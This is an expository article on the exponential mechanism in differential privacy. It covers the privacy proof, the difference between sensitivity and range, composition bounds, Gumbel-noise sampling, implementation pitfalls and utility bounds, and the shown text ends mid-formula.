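# The exponential mechanism in differential privacy: how it selects outputs and when it is optimal

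## Differential privacy and the problem of choosing an output

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing results computed from personal data. It requires that no single person's record have more than a slight effect on the published result. The data holder draws that result at random from a probability distribution, which must stay nearly the same when any one record changes. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith set out the definition in 2006. *Information Design for Differential Privacy* (Schmutte and Yoder, 2022) lists the US Census Bureau, Google, Apple and Meta among the organisations that have since adopted it.

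The exponential mechanism is one of the basic methods for achieving differential privacy. It suits cases where the output must be chosen from a set of candidates, such as prices, names or routes, and some candidates are better than others. The method picks one at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with the candidate's quality. McSherry and Talwar introduced it in 2007 in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*. They had auctions in mind, since a bidder who can barely move the outcome has little to gain by lying. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, credits them with first suggesting that differential privacy might be useful in game theory.

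### What the definition requires

A dataset d is a list of n records, one per person. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. In *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) distinguish between neighbours that differ by the addition or removal of a record and those that differ by the exchange of one record for another. Exchange is the convention here because it keeps n fixed and fits the case of a bidder who changes a bid. The choice affects constants. An exchange is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε under addition or removal becomes at worst 2ε under exchange.

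A mechanism M is a randomised rule that maps each dataset to a probability distribution over outputs. It is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours d and d′ and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S].

The privacy parameter is ε, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. When ε = 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105, so changing one person's record can raise the probability of any event by at most about 10.5%. The inequality holds for the two datasets in either order, so it also limits how far the probability can fall. If an outcome has a 10% chance with Anna's true record in the data, it has a chance between 9.05% and 11.05% with any other record in its place. At ε = 0, every dataset yields the same distribution, which is perfectly private but useless. At ε = 5, the probability can change by a factor of about 148, so the guarantee is weak.

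The inequality also limits what an adversary can infer from the output, an interpretation that Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) develop at length in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*. Suppose an adversary knows every record except Anna's and has narrowed hers down to two possibilities, healthy or ill. He applies a test to the output to decide between them. If the test wrongly declares her ill 5% of the time when she is healthy, then at ε = 0.1 it correctly declares her ill at most 5.5% of the time when she is ill, so the output barely helps him distinguish the two cases. This limit holds regardless of how clever he is or what other databases he has.

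The guarantee does not protect a person from every harm that a study's findings may cause. If a medical study establishes that smoking causes cancer, a smoker's insurer may raise his premiums. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) do not count this as a breach of his privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without his record.

If k people's records change, applying the inequality in the definition k times shows that the probability of any output can change by a factor of at most exp(kε). For ten changed records at ε = 0.1, that factor is about 2.7. Any dataset of n records can be turned into any other of the same size by changing at most n records, one at a time, so an output that is possible under one dataset must be possible under all of them. A private mechanism's set of possible outputs therefore cannot depend on the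 data.

Dwork and Roth show that a differentially private mechanism must use randomness unless it ignores the data. If a deterministic rule gives different outputs on two datasets, then changing the first dataset into the second one record at a time must change the output at some step. The datasets just before and after that step differ in only one record. An adversary who knows that the true dataset is one of these two can tell which from the output, and so learns that record with certainty.

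### Noise for a count

The simplest way to supply the randomness is to add noise to a number. The amount of noise depends on the number's sensitivity, which is the most the number can change when one person's record changes. A count of patients with diabetes has sensitivity 1. The average age of 10,000 people aged between 0 and 100 has sensitivity 0.01.

Laplace noise of scale b is a random number x with density exp(−|x|/b)/(2b), which peaks sharply at zero and decays exponentially on both sides. Adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to a count f(d) makes the published number ε-differentially private. The density of the published number at a point z is proportional to exp(−ε·|z − f(d)|). A neighbouring dataset has a count within 1 of f(d), so the distance from z to the count changes by at most 1, and the ratio of the two densities is at most exp(ε). The same argument works for a number with sensitivity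 Δ if the noise has scale Δ/ε.

At ε = 0.1, the published count is off by 10 on average, and by more than 30 about one time in twenty. The size of this error does not depend on the size of the dataset, so it hardly matters in a count of 50,000 patients but makes the count useless for a ward of twelve.

The published count may come out negative or fractional, and the hospital may want to round it. Doing so is safe. Changing a mechanism's output by a rule that does not look at the data again, which the literature calls post-processing, cannot weaken privacy. Let g be such a rule and let T be the set of outputs that g sends into S. Then

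Pr[g(M(d)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(d) ∈ T] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(d′) ∈ T] = exp(ε) · Pr[g(M(d′)) ∈ S].

If g is random, applying it is equivalent to choosing a deterministic function at random and applying that. The inequality holds for each deterministic function, so it also holds when we average over them. This result lets a publisher round an output. More importantly, it lets readers adjust a published number based on what they already believe without weakening the privacy guarantee for the people in the data.

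### When noise on the best answer fails

When the data determine which choice is best, computing that choice and adding noise to it can produce a bad one. Dwork and Roth show this with a pumpkin sale, and the figures here are adapted from their example. A seller with plenty of stock must set one price for everyone. Three buyers will pay up to $1.00 and a fourth will pay up to $4.01.

| Price | Buyers | Revenue |
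|---|---|---|
| $0.99 | 4 | $3.96 |
| $1.00 | 4 | $4.00 |
| $1.01 | 1 | $1.01 |
| $4.00 | 1 | $4.00 |
| $4.01 | 1 | $4.01 |
| $4.02 | 0 | $0.00 |

The best price is $4.01. If the seller adds Laplace noise to it, the noise is positive half the time, and then nobody buys. Reducing the noise does not help, because raising the price by even one cent cuts revenue from its maximum to zero. Adding noise to a price of $1.00 would be little better, because three of the four buyers leave if the price rises by one cent.

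The seller could not reduce the noise much in any case. If the fourth buyer bids $1.00 instead of $4.01, the best price drops to $1.00, so the sensitivity of the best price is at least $3.01. At ε = 0.1, the Laplace mechanism would therefore add noise with a scale of at least $30 to a price of about $4.

The same problem occurs in a bigger market. With 250 copies of the example, 750 buyers bid $1.00 and 250 bid $4.01. A price of $4.01 earns $1,002.50, and a price of $1.00 earns $1,000. If one high bidder drops to $1.00, the higher price earns only $998.49, so the best price again falls by $3.01 because of one person among a thousand. McSherry and Talwar designed their mechanism with both problems in mind: one participant can greatly change the best price, and a small error in the price can wipe out the revenue.

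But look at the revenues instead of the prices. At any fixed price, one buyer's change of mind moves revenue by at most that price, which here means at most $4.01 in about $1,000. So although the identity of the best price is fragile, the quality of each price is stable. The way out is to work with a score function q(d, r), which gives the quality of each output r for each dataset d. Its sensitivity Δ is the most that one person's record can change the score of any output:

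Δ = max |q(d, r) − q(d′, r)|, over all outputs r and all neighbours d and d′.

This definition compares the same output's score on two datasets. It does not limit how sharply the score can drop from one output to the next, so the drop between $4.01 and $4.02 does not increase Δ.

Some outputs, such as a name or a delivery route, cannot have noise added to them. They can still be scored, for example by the number of people who bear the name or the length of the route, and one option is to add noise to the scores. Dwork and Roth consider finding the most common first name in a census of more than 300 million people, with 10,000 candidate names. They calculate that at ε = 1 (with neighbours that differ by one added or removed person), Laplace noise would, with 95% probability, change no name's count by more than about 12. The name with the largest noisy count is then either the most common name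 or one with nearly the same count. The exponential mechanism instead turns the scores directly into probabilities of selection.

The two questions here are how to select an output privately, given a score for every candidate, and when the exponential mechanism does this as well as any private mechanism could.

### The privacy design problem

The second question has no answer until someone says what "as well as" means. Dwork and Roth remark that a numerical measure of privacy loss lets one compare techniques: fix the bound, and ask which technique is more accurate. The privacy design problem makes that comparison exact. It has these ingredients:

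- a prior p(d), which gives the probability of each dataset before anyone has seen the data;
- a utility u(d, r), which gives the value of output r when the dataset is d (or a loss, such as squared error, to minimise instead);
- the constraint of ε-differential privacy.

Write M(r | d) for the probability that the mechanism returns r on dataset d. With finitely many outputs, the problem is to choose these probabilities so as to maximise expected utility,

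Σ p(d) · M(r | d) · u(d, r), summed over all d and r,

subject to M(r | d) ≤ exp(ε) · M(r | d′) for every output r and every pair of neighbours. *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms*, a 2008 paper discussed at length in the literature on counts, is an early treatment of a problem of this kind.

 In *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms* the constraint carries a single factor α, which stands for exp(−ε).

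The prior appears in the objective but not in the privacy constraint. Schmutte and Yoder stress that a private mechanism stays private whatever the data turn out to be and whatever an attacker believes, but its usefulness is an average over one particular set of beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, the output may be much less useful, though the people in the data lose no privacy.

They also require the designer to commit to a mechanism before seeing the data. Otherwise, a designer could look at the dataset d and then adopt the rule "always publish d". This rule gives the same output on every input, so it satisfies the definition with ε = 0, yet it reveals the whole dataset.

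The smallest case, with one person who has one secret bit, can be solved by hand. The output is a guess at the bit, and utility is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Let x be the probability of a correct guess when the bit is 1, and y the probability when it is 0. The privacy constraint gives x ≤ exp(ε)·(1 − y) and y ≤ exp(ε)·(1 − x). Adding these gives x + y ≤ 2·exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)). If both values of the bit are equally likely, expected utility is (x + y)/2, so the best mechanism reports the true bit with probability exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)) and the opposite bit otherwise. At ε = ln 3, about 1.1, that probability is 3/4. This matches randomised response, a coin-flipping technique that survey researchers have used since the 1960s to ask about embarrassing or illegal conduct.

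At ε = 0.1, the best mechanism reports the true bit only 52.5% of the time. If the prior changes so that the bit is 1 with probability 60%, always guessing 1 is better than the randomised report, because it is correct 60% of the time without using any data. The optimal mechanism therefore changes with the prior, even though the privacy constraint stays the same. However, a user with the 60% prior who received the randomised report could do equally well by ignoring it and guessing 1, which is a form of post-processing.

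Larger cases are hard to solve this way. The objective and the constraints are linear in the probabilities M(r | d), so with finitely many datasets and outputs the design problem is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve. But a hundred people with one bit each have 2^100 possible datasets, about 10^30, and the program must include a probability distribution for each one.

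## The definition: score, base measure and privacy guarantee

The exponential mechanism needs a score function q, a base measure μ and a positive number η. On dataset d it returns output r with probability

M(r | d) = μ(r)·exp(η·q(d, r)) / Z(d),

where Z(d) is the sum of μ(s)·exp(η·q(d, s)) over all outputs s. This sum is the normaliser, and dividing by it turns the weights into probabilities. If the outputs form a continuum, such as the real line, an integral replaces the sum and the formula gives a density.

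Suppose four candidates have scores 10, 9, 7 and 2, and μ gives them equal weight. Their chances of selection are:

| Score | 10 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1/2 | 0.541 | 0.328 | 0.121 | 0.010 |
| η = 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.0002 |

A larger η favours high-scoring candidates more strongly. At η = 0 the mechanism would draw from μ alone, regardless of the data. The selection probabilities depend on the scores only through their differences. With equal base weights, a candidate that scores g points below another is exp(−ηg) times as likely to be selected, so adding 1,000 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

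Ted, who writes the blog *Ted is writing things*, motivates the exponential shape with a vote among books. Suppose the privacy constraint lets one extra voter at most double a book's chance of selection. A book three votes behind the leader would tie with three more votes, so it must start with at least 1/8 of the leader's chance. A book k votes behind needs at least 1/2^k. The exponential curve therefore falls about as fast as privacy allows. This argument treats the leader's chance as fixed, but an extra vote changes the normaliser and therefore every book's chance.

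### What each ingredient may depend on

Only q may depend on the data. The designer must fix μ, η and the list of candidates before seeing the data, although μ and η may depend on ε.

The list is easy to overlook. Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*, wanted to report the most popular items, such as articles, without first listing every possible item. A list drawn from the data breaks the rule that a private mechanism's possible outputs cannot depend on the data, so they settle for a weaker guarantee, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the definition:

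Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε)·Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

The base measure μ weights the outputs before anyone consults the data. Doubling μ(r) has the same effect as adding (ln 2)/η points to r's score. In the example with η = 1/2, that is about 1.39 points, and doubling the weight of the candidate with score 7 raises its chance from 0.121 to 0.215. Textbook versions often leave μ out, which amounts to weighting all candidates equally. On the real line the usual choice is length, so intervals of equal length get equal weight. Awan and Rao (2021), in *Privacy-Aware Rejection Sampling*, note that a probability distribution resembling a prior can also serve, and that when the outputs are functions in an infinite-dimensional space, no analogue of length exists, so the designer has to choose another base measure.

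The normaliser must also be finite, as it always is when there are finitely many candidates. With infinitely many, it may not be finite. For example, if every integer has the same score and the same base weight, the sum diverges and the formula defines no distribution. The same happens on the whole real line when the base measure is length and the score has a lower bound. A base measure with finite total weight prevents this, provided the score has an upper bound. Smith (2023), in *Selection Problems, the Exponential Mechanism, and Report Noisy Max*, requires a finite normaliser for every dataset, but when Δ is finite, checking one dataset is enough. Exchanging a record multiplies each term of Z(d) by at most exp(ηΔ), so n exchanges multiply the total by at most exp(nηΔ), which keeps a finite sum finite.

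### The privacy proof

Take neighbours d and d′ and any output r. The base weight μ(r) cancels from the ratio of the two probabilities, which leaves

M(r | d) / M(r | d′) = exp(η·(q(d, r) − q(d′, r))) · Z(d′)/Z(d).

The score of r differs by at most Δ between the two datasets, so the first factor is at most exp(ηΔ). For the second, compare the normalisers term by term. Each term μ(s)·exp(η·q(d′, s)) is at most exp(ηΔ) times the matching term in Z(d), so Z(d′) is at most exp(ηΔ)·Z(d). Multiplying the two bounds gives exp(2ηΔ). Adding up over the outputs in any set S extends the bound from single outputs to sets, so the mechanism is ε-differentially private with

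ε = 2ηΔ.

The base measure μ must not depend on the data, because μ(r) cancels only if it is the same for both datasets. Otherwise, the ratio of the two base weights would multiply the bound.

Both factors in the bound can be close to their maximum at the same time. Suppose twelve people vote between A and B, the score is the number of votes, and A leads by 10 to 2. With η = 1/2, B wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), about 0.018. If one of A's supporters switches, the score becomes 9 to 3 and B's probability rises to 1/(1 + e³), about 0.047. This is an increase by a factor of 2.64, close to the theorem's limit of e, about 2.72. B's own weight grew by a factor of exp(1/2), while the normaliser, which consisted almost entirely of A's weight, shrank by nearly the same factor.

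Two published conventions use ε for different things. McSherry and Talwar (2007) weighted outputs by exp(εq) and proved a guarantee of 2εΔ, so their ε is the coefficient written η here. Ilvento (2019), in *Implementing the Exponential Mechanism with Base-2 Differential Privacy*, keeps that form but adds a minus sign because lower scores are better in her version. Smith uses the usual textbook form, exp(εq/(2Δ)), whose guarantee is ε. The difference matters when copying a formula into code. With ε = Δ = 1, the textbook form selects the best of the four candidates above with probability 0.541. McSherry and Talwar's form raises that probability to 0.705, but the general theorem then gives a privacy guarantee of only 2, instead of 1.

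### When the factor of 2 can go

The proof assumes that the score of r rises while the normaliser falls. Sometimes that cannot happen.

One such case arises when neighbours differ by the addition or removal of a record, and an added record can raise scores but never lower them. Vote counts behave this way, as does revenue at a fixed price when a new buyer arrives. When a record joins, the weight of r grows by at most a factor of exp(ηΔ) and the normaliser cannot shrink. When a record leaves, the weight of r cannot grow and the normaliser shrinks by at most a factor of exp(ηΔ). In both cases the probability of r rises by at most a factor of exp(ηΔ), so ε = ηΔ. For a count of first names, with Δ = 1, the designer can then use η = 1 at ε = 1 and get the second row of the table instead of the first.

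This saving disappears when neighbours differ by an exchange, because an exchange can lower A's score and raise B's, as happened when the voter switched. Whether the factor of 2 can be dropped for counts therefore depends on which definition of neighbour a source uses.

The other case is a normaliser that is the same for every dataset. Then Z(d′)/Z(d) = 1, the second half of the proof costs nothing, and again ε = ηΔ. Laplace noise is an example. Let f(d) be a number with sensitivity Δ, let the outputs be the whole real line with length as the base measure, and let the score be minus the distance from the truth:

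q(d, r) = −|r − f(d)|.

This score has sensitivity Δ too, by the same argument as for a count. The normaliser is the integral of exp(−η|r − f(d)|) over all r. Each side of f(d) contributes 1/η, so the total is 2/η wherever f(d) lies. The density is therefore

(η/2)·exp(−η·|r − f(d)|),

which is Laplace noise of scale 1/η. Since ε = ηΔ, the scale is the familiar Δ/ε. Had the designer relied on the general theorem, the noise would have had scale 2Δ/ε, twice as much as needed. Smith accordingly describes the Laplace mechanism as only "almost" a special case: the family contains it, but the standard calibration misses it.

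If the line has ends, the normaliser depends on f(d). Suppose the designer restricts the outputs to the interval from 0 to 100 and takes η = 0.1. The normaliser is about 10.0 if f(d) = 0, because only one side of the curve remains, and about 10.95 if f(d) = 1. The density at r = 0 then differs between the two cases by a factor of about 1.21, which corresponds to ε ≈ 0.19. This is almost twice the 0.1 that holds on the whole line, and close to the general theorem's bound of 0.2. A base measure that puts extra weight at the ends can equalise the normalisers, and a later section constructs such measures.

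Randomised response also has a constant normaliser. If the true bit scores 1 and the false bit scores 0, the normaliser is exp(η) + 1 for either bit, so η can be set to ε. At ε = ln 3, this reports the true bit 75% of the time, whereas the textbook calibration, η = (ln 3)/2, would report it only 63.4% of the time.

### Range in place of sensitivity

Sensitivity can also overstate how much the mechanism reveals. Jinshuo Dong's blog post *Exponential Mechanisms* (2020) gives an example in which the dataset x and the output y are each a single bit. The scores x + y and 100x + y have sensitivities 1 and 100, yet they define the same mechanism, because the term in x is the same for both outputs and cancels. Two analysts running identical code could therefore report guarantees of 2η and 200η. Both figures are too high, since the output does not depend on x and the true ε is 0.

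*Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (Dong, Durfee and Rogers, 2019) addresses this problem by measuring how unevenly the scores change. For neighbours d and d′, this unevenness is the largest value of q(d, r) − q(d′, r) over all outputs r, minus the smallest. The range R of the score is the maximum unevenness over all pairs of neighbours. In Dong's example, both outputs' scores change by the same amount, so R = 0.

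The mechanism's guarantee is ηR. To see why, write L(r) for the logarithm of M(r | d)/M(r | d′), which the literature calls the privacy loss at r. From the ratio in the proof,

L(r) = η·(q(d, r) − q(d′, r)) + ln(Z(d′)/Z(d)).

The last term is the same for every output. The values of L(r) therefore lie in an interval of length at most ηR, and the normalisers affect only its position. Durfee and Rogers call this property bounded range. The interval must contain 0, because probabilities that sum to 1 cannot all rise or all fall, so the absolute value of L(r) is at most ηR for every output.

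No score changes by more than Δ, so R is at most 2Δ and the new bound is never worse than the old one. If adding a record can only raise scores, every difference lies between 0 and Δ (or between −Δ and 0), so R is at most Δ. This gives the saving for counts without a separate proof. It does not give the saving for Laplace noise, because the scores of outputs far to the left of f(d) and those far to the right change by Δ in opposite directions, so R = 2Δ.

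In the voting example, when A's supporter switched to B, the log-probability of B rose by 0.97 and that of A fell by 0.03. These changes span a window of length exactly 1, which is ηR with η = 1/2 and R = 2. If we knew only that a mechanism was 1-differentially private, we would have to allow for losses anywhere from −1 to 1, a window twice as long.

### What bounded range saves over many selections

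The shorter window doesn't change the guarantee for a single selection. It helps when an analyst makes many selections from the same data, because it makes outcomes that reveal a lot rare, and the losses partly cancel across selections.

Concentrated differential privacy is a convenient way to track the total privacy loss when several mechanisms run on the same data. The loss L is random when r is drawn from M(· | d). The mechanism has concentrated parameter ρ if, for all neighbours and every λ > 0, the expected value of exp(λL) is at most exp(λ(λ + 1)ρ). The values of ρ for the different mechanisms add up. Any ε-differentially private mechanism has ρ at most ε²/2. Mark Cesar and Ryan Rogers improved this bound to ε²/8 for the exponential mechanism in *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating* (2020), and *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* (Rogers and Steinke, 2021) gives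 a short proof.

It rests on Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for random variables confined to an interval. For a loss confined to a window of length ε, the lemma states that, for every real λ,

E[exp(λL)] ≤ exp(λ·E[L] + λ²ε²/8).

Setting λ = −1 makes the left side the sum of M(r | d)·M(r | d′)/M(r | d), which is 1, so E[L] is at most ε²/8. Substituting this back for positive λ gives the required bound, exp(λ(λ + 1)ε²/8). The bound depends on the loss only through the square of the width of its window, so halving the width divides ρ by four.

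Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, replaced these bounds with exact ones. For a window of length ε, the worst possible value is

ρ = ε/(exp(ε) − 1) + ln((exp(ε) − 1)/ε) − 1.

Their formulas give the following values of ρ for mechanisms with the same guarantee ε:

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any private mechanism, at worst | 0.00500 | 0.462 | 3.86 |
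| Laplace noise | 0.00484 | 0.368 | 3.02 |
| Bounded range, at worst | 0.00125 | 0.123 | 1.67 |

The factor of four is nearly exact when privacy is strong and shrinks to about 2.3 at ε = 4. Laplace noise gains little because its window has the full length 2ε. A constant normaliser lets the designer double η, but this also doubles the window's length.

In the more familiar terms of ε and δ, consider 100 selections at ε = 0.1 each. Adding the guarantees gives a total ε of 10. If the analyst tolerates δ = 10⁻⁶, other bounds give a lower total for the same algorithm. A standard composition bound for arbitrary private mechanisms gives about 5.76, Durfee and Rogers's bound for bounded-range mechanisms gives 3.13, and a later refinement by Dong and colleagues gives 2.75.

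When the analyst fixes all the selections in advance, Dong and colleagues can compute the best possible bound exactly, and it permits about four times as many queries as the best bound for general private mechanisms. For counts under addition and removal, the saving from range is a further gain. Jinshuo Dong's blog post puts the combined gain over the classical analysis at a factor of 4 in the privacy parameter, or 16 times as many queries in the limit of many queries. The setting was LinkedIn, where advertisers ask which articles are popular with, say, data scientists in San Francisco. Dong remarks that advertisers could probably manage with 16 queries a day but not with one.

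Dong and colleagues show that analysts who choose each query after seeing the previous answers can extract more information from exponential mechanisms than analysts who commit to their queries in advance, even when every query has the same ε. For a given t between 0 and ε, the worst case is a mechanism with two outcomes, whose privacy loss is either t or t − ε. With a larger t, the loss of t exposes the person more but is less likely. An adversary can therefore choose a larger t if the first few losses were low, and a smaller t if they were high. General private mechanisms offer no such choice, because their worst case is always randomised response, with a loss of either ε or −ε. Dong and colleagues believe the extra leakage is small, but they have no strong upper bound on it.

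### Sampling by adding Gumbel noise

With finitely many candidates, there is a way to run the mechanism without computing the normaliser. Draw an independent number G_r for each candidate from the Gumbel distribution, for which Pr[G ≤ x] = exp(−exp(−x)). A computer can do this by taking a uniform random number U between 0 and 1 and returning −ln(−ln U). Then select the candidate with the largest value of

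η·q(d, r) + ln μ(r) + G_r.

With equal base weights, this amounts to adding Gumbel noise of scale 1/η to each score and picking the highest.

To check that the probabilities are right, write w for the weight μ(r)·exp(η·q(d, r)) of candidate r. Its noisy value is below x with probability exp(−w·exp(−x)), and has density w·exp(−x)·exp(−w·exp(−x)). All the other candidates are below x with probability exp(−(Z − w)·exp(−x)), because multiplying their separate probabilities adds their weights in the exponent. So r wins with probability

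∫ w·exp(−x)·exp(−Z·exp(−x)) dx = w/Z,

which is the exponential mechanism's formula.

Listing the candidates with the k highest noisy scores, in order, gives the same distribution as running the mechanism k times and removing each winner before the next round. A ranked list therefore needs only one pass through the data, though the privacy loss is still that of k selections. The publisher must release only the names, not the noisy scores. Durfee and Rogers point out that a score with Gumbel noise added, unlike one with Laplace noise, is not differentially private if published. The lower tail of the Gumbel distribution falls so steeply that a small shift can change the density there by an arbitrarily large factor.

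Other noise distributions also work for selection. Smith's version draws its noise from the exponential distribution and satisfies differential privacy with the same ε. But Rogers and Steinke note that such variants lack the improved bounded-range guarantee, so the choice of noise matters when an analyst plans many selections.

Rounding in software can break the privacy guarantee. Ilvento attacks a direct implementation that computes each weight, adds them up and draws an outcome. The attacker supplies a score function with sensitivity 1 under which all k outcomes are equally good if Alice is absent, but all except one are a point worse if she is present. The attacker also worsens every score by the same large amount. This change would cancel in exact arithmetic, but in software it makes the smaller weights round to zero. Only one outcome can then occur if Alice is in the data, while any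 of the k can occur if she is not, so for large k a single run nearly always reveals whether she is present. Ilvento's fix uses powers of 2 instead of e so that the program can calculate the weights exactly.

Running time can also leak information about the data. When the outputs form a continuum, a program may use rejection sampling, which proposes outputs from a simpler distribution and accepts each with a suitable probability until one is accepted. If the proposal distribution and its scaling do not depend on the data, the overall acceptance rate is proportional to the normaliser Z(d). Awan and Rao prove that the running time is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε unless this rate is the same for every dataset. A normaliser that varies with the data can therefore break the privacy guarantee even when the sampler's output has exactly the right distribution. Awan and Rao propose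 samplers whose running time is independent of the data.

### Is every private mechanism an exponential mechanism?

Ilvento repeats a claim common in the literature, that any differentially private mechanism is an exponential mechanism with a suitable score. Dong and colleagues call it folklore. The proof takes a few lines. Let M be any ε-differentially private mechanism with finitely many outputs, and drop any output that never occurs. Set μ(r) = 1 and η = 1, and use the log-probability as the score:

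q(d, r) = ln M(r | d).

The weight of r is then exp(ln M(r | d)) = M(r | d). These weights sum to 1, so the exponential mechanism reproduces M exactly. The same argument works for continuous outputs, with the log-density in place of the log-probability.

Differential privacy bounds the change in ln M(r | d) between neighbours by ε, so using ln M(r | d) as the score gives a sensitivity Δ of at most ε. With η = 1, the privacy bound from the general theorem, 2ηΔ, can be as large as 2ε, even though the original mechanism is ε-private. The extra factor of 2 arises because the theorem allows the normaliser to change between neighbours, while here it is always 1.

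A different score for the same mechanism can sometimes recover the factor of two, because the log-probability is not always the least sensitive choice. This is impossible for randomised response. Any two scores that produce the same mechanism with the same η can differ only by a term that depends on the data alone and a term that depends on the output alone, and neither affects the range R. When the bit changes in randomised response, the log-probability of one answer rises by ε and that of the other falls by ε, so ηR = 2ε for every possible score. Since 2Δ is never less than R, the general theorem cannot give a guarantee better than 2ε for this mechanism.

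Whether every private mechanism is an exponential mechanism therefore depends on the definition. Every private mechanism, including the best and the most useless, can be written in the form μ(r)·exp(η·q(d, r))/Z(d). The textbook version, which sets η = ε/(2Δ), covers only mechanisms whose privacy losses fit in an interval of length ε. This excludes ε-private randomised response, which is the optimal way to report one bit when both values are equally likely.

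The universal version also doesn't help a designer, because writing down the log-probability of the best mechanism requires already knowing that mechanism. If the score is unrestricted, the exponential mechanism is trivially optimal for every privacy design problem that has a solution. Optimality becomes a substantive question once we tie q to what the user values, for instance by requiring q to be the utility u itself, and limit the choice of μ. Some member of that smaller family may or may not beat every other private mechanism.

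## How close the selected output comes to the best one

Suppose the score measures what the user cares about. Any private mechanism must sometimes return a poor output, because it has to give every possible output some probability on every dataset. The likely quality of the output depends on η and on how much of the base measure lies on good outputs.

Fix a dataset d and let q* be the best score on it. The shortfall is q* minus the score of the selected output. Scale μ so that its total mass is 1, which leaves the mechanism unchanged, and let μ(G_s) be the mass of the outputs that score within s of q*. Then for any t larger than s,

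Pr[shortfall ≥ t] ≤ exp(−η(t − s)) / μ(G_s).

The outputs that fall short by t or more have a mass of at most 1, so their total weight is at most exp(η(q* − t)). The outputs within s of the best contribute at least μ(G_s)·exp(η(q* − s)) to the normaliser. Dividing the first quantity by the second proves the bound. McSherry and Talwar proved the case t = 2s in their original paper.

With finitely many outputs and equal base weights, take s = 0. At least one output attains the best score, so μ(G_0) is at least 1/|R|, where |R| is the number of outputs, and the bound becomes |R|·exp(−ηt). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability β, with the textbook choice η = ε/(2Δ), shows that with probability at least 1 − β the shortfall is at most

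(2Δ/ε)·(ln|R| + ln(1/β)).

For 1,000 outputs with ε = Δ = 1 and β = 0.05, this is 2·(6.91 + 3.00), or about 19.8. If the score is a number of votes, a candidate who leads all 999 others by 20 votes is selected at least 95% of the time, regardless of the number of voters. A thousand times as many candidates would add only 13.8 votes to the required lead.

The bound is also nearly exact. If one candidate scores 19.7 points higher than each of the other 999, the mechanism picks one of the others 5% of the time, because their tiny individual chances add up.

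### What a good base measure buys

If the base weights are unequal, ln(1/μ(r*)) replaces ln|R| in the bound, where r* is the best output. Suppose the designer gives one of the 1,000 candidates half of the mass before seeing the data and spreads the rest evenly. If that candidate turns out to be the best, the bound falls from 19.8 to 2·(ln 2 + ln 20), about 7.4. If another candidate is best, its mass is 1/1998 instead of 1/1000, and the bound rises to 21.2.

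| Mass on the favourite | Bound if the favourite is best | Bound if another candidate is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (equal weights) | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| 50% | 7.4 | 21.2 |
| 99.9% | 6.0 | 33.6 |

Putting the first half of the mass on the output the designer expects to be best is a good bet, because it narrows the gap to the best score by 12.4 points if the designer is right and widens it by 1.4 if the designer is wrong. Raising that share from 50% to 99.9% narrows the gap by a further 1.4 points if the designer is right and widens it by a further 12.4 if the designer is wrong. The mechanism never selects an output that has no mass, however well it scores.

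The same idea works for an infinite list of candidates, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, when candidate k has a mass of 2^(−k). At ε = Δ = 1, each place further down the list adds 2·ln 2, or about 1.39 points, to the bound.

### Continuous outputs

When the outputs form a continuum, a single best output usually has no mass, so setting s = 0 would mean dividing by zero. The volume of near-optimal outputs then replaces the count. Brown and He (2026) work through the case of a median in *Exponential Mechanism and Inverse Sensitivity*.

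Suppose we want to estimate the median income of n people whose incomes lie between $0 and $1,000,000. In the worst case, changing one income moves the median across the whole range, so Laplace noise calibrated to that sensitivity would obscure the answer. Brown and He instead score each possible answer y by −n·|1/2 − F(y)|, where F(y) is the fraction of people with incomes of at most y. The score is minus the number of people separating y from the middle of the ranking, so changing one income changes it by at most 1.

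Suppose the analyst wants an answer between the 45th and 55th percentiles. Answers outside that band have scores below −0.05n. To bound their probability, Brown and He compare them with the answers in a band half as wide, between the 47.5th and 52.5th percentiles, which score at least −0.025n. (Comparing them with the full band fails, because the exponential factors cancel.) If the narrower band is W dollars wide, the probability of a bad answer is at most

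(1,000,000/W)·exp(−εn/80).

With W = $4,000 and ε = 1, about 680 people are enough to bring this down to 5%. If the band were only $1 wide, about 1,345 people would be enough. That is slightly less than twice as many people for a band 4,000 times narrower, because the required sample size depends on the width only through its logarithm.

But the logarithm doesn't help when the target has width zero. If everyone earns exactly $50,000, then F(y) is 0 below that figure and 1 from there upwards. Every answer scores −n/2, so the mechanism draws uniformly from the whole range however large n is. The inverse sensitivity score, which Brown and He also describe, fixes half of this problem. It is minus the number of records that would have to change to make y the true median, so $50,000 scores 0 and every other answer scores about −n/2. However, with length as the base measure, the single point $50,000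 still has no mass.

The fix also requires moving half of the base measure onto the 1,001 multiples of $1,000 from $0 to $1,000,000. The best answer then has a mass of 1/2002, and with 100 people and ε = 1, the mechanism fails to select it in fewer than one in ten million runs.

The tail bound also gives a bound on the average shortfall. Integrating it over t gives

expected shortfall ≤ s + (1/η)·(ln(1/μ(G_s)) + 1),

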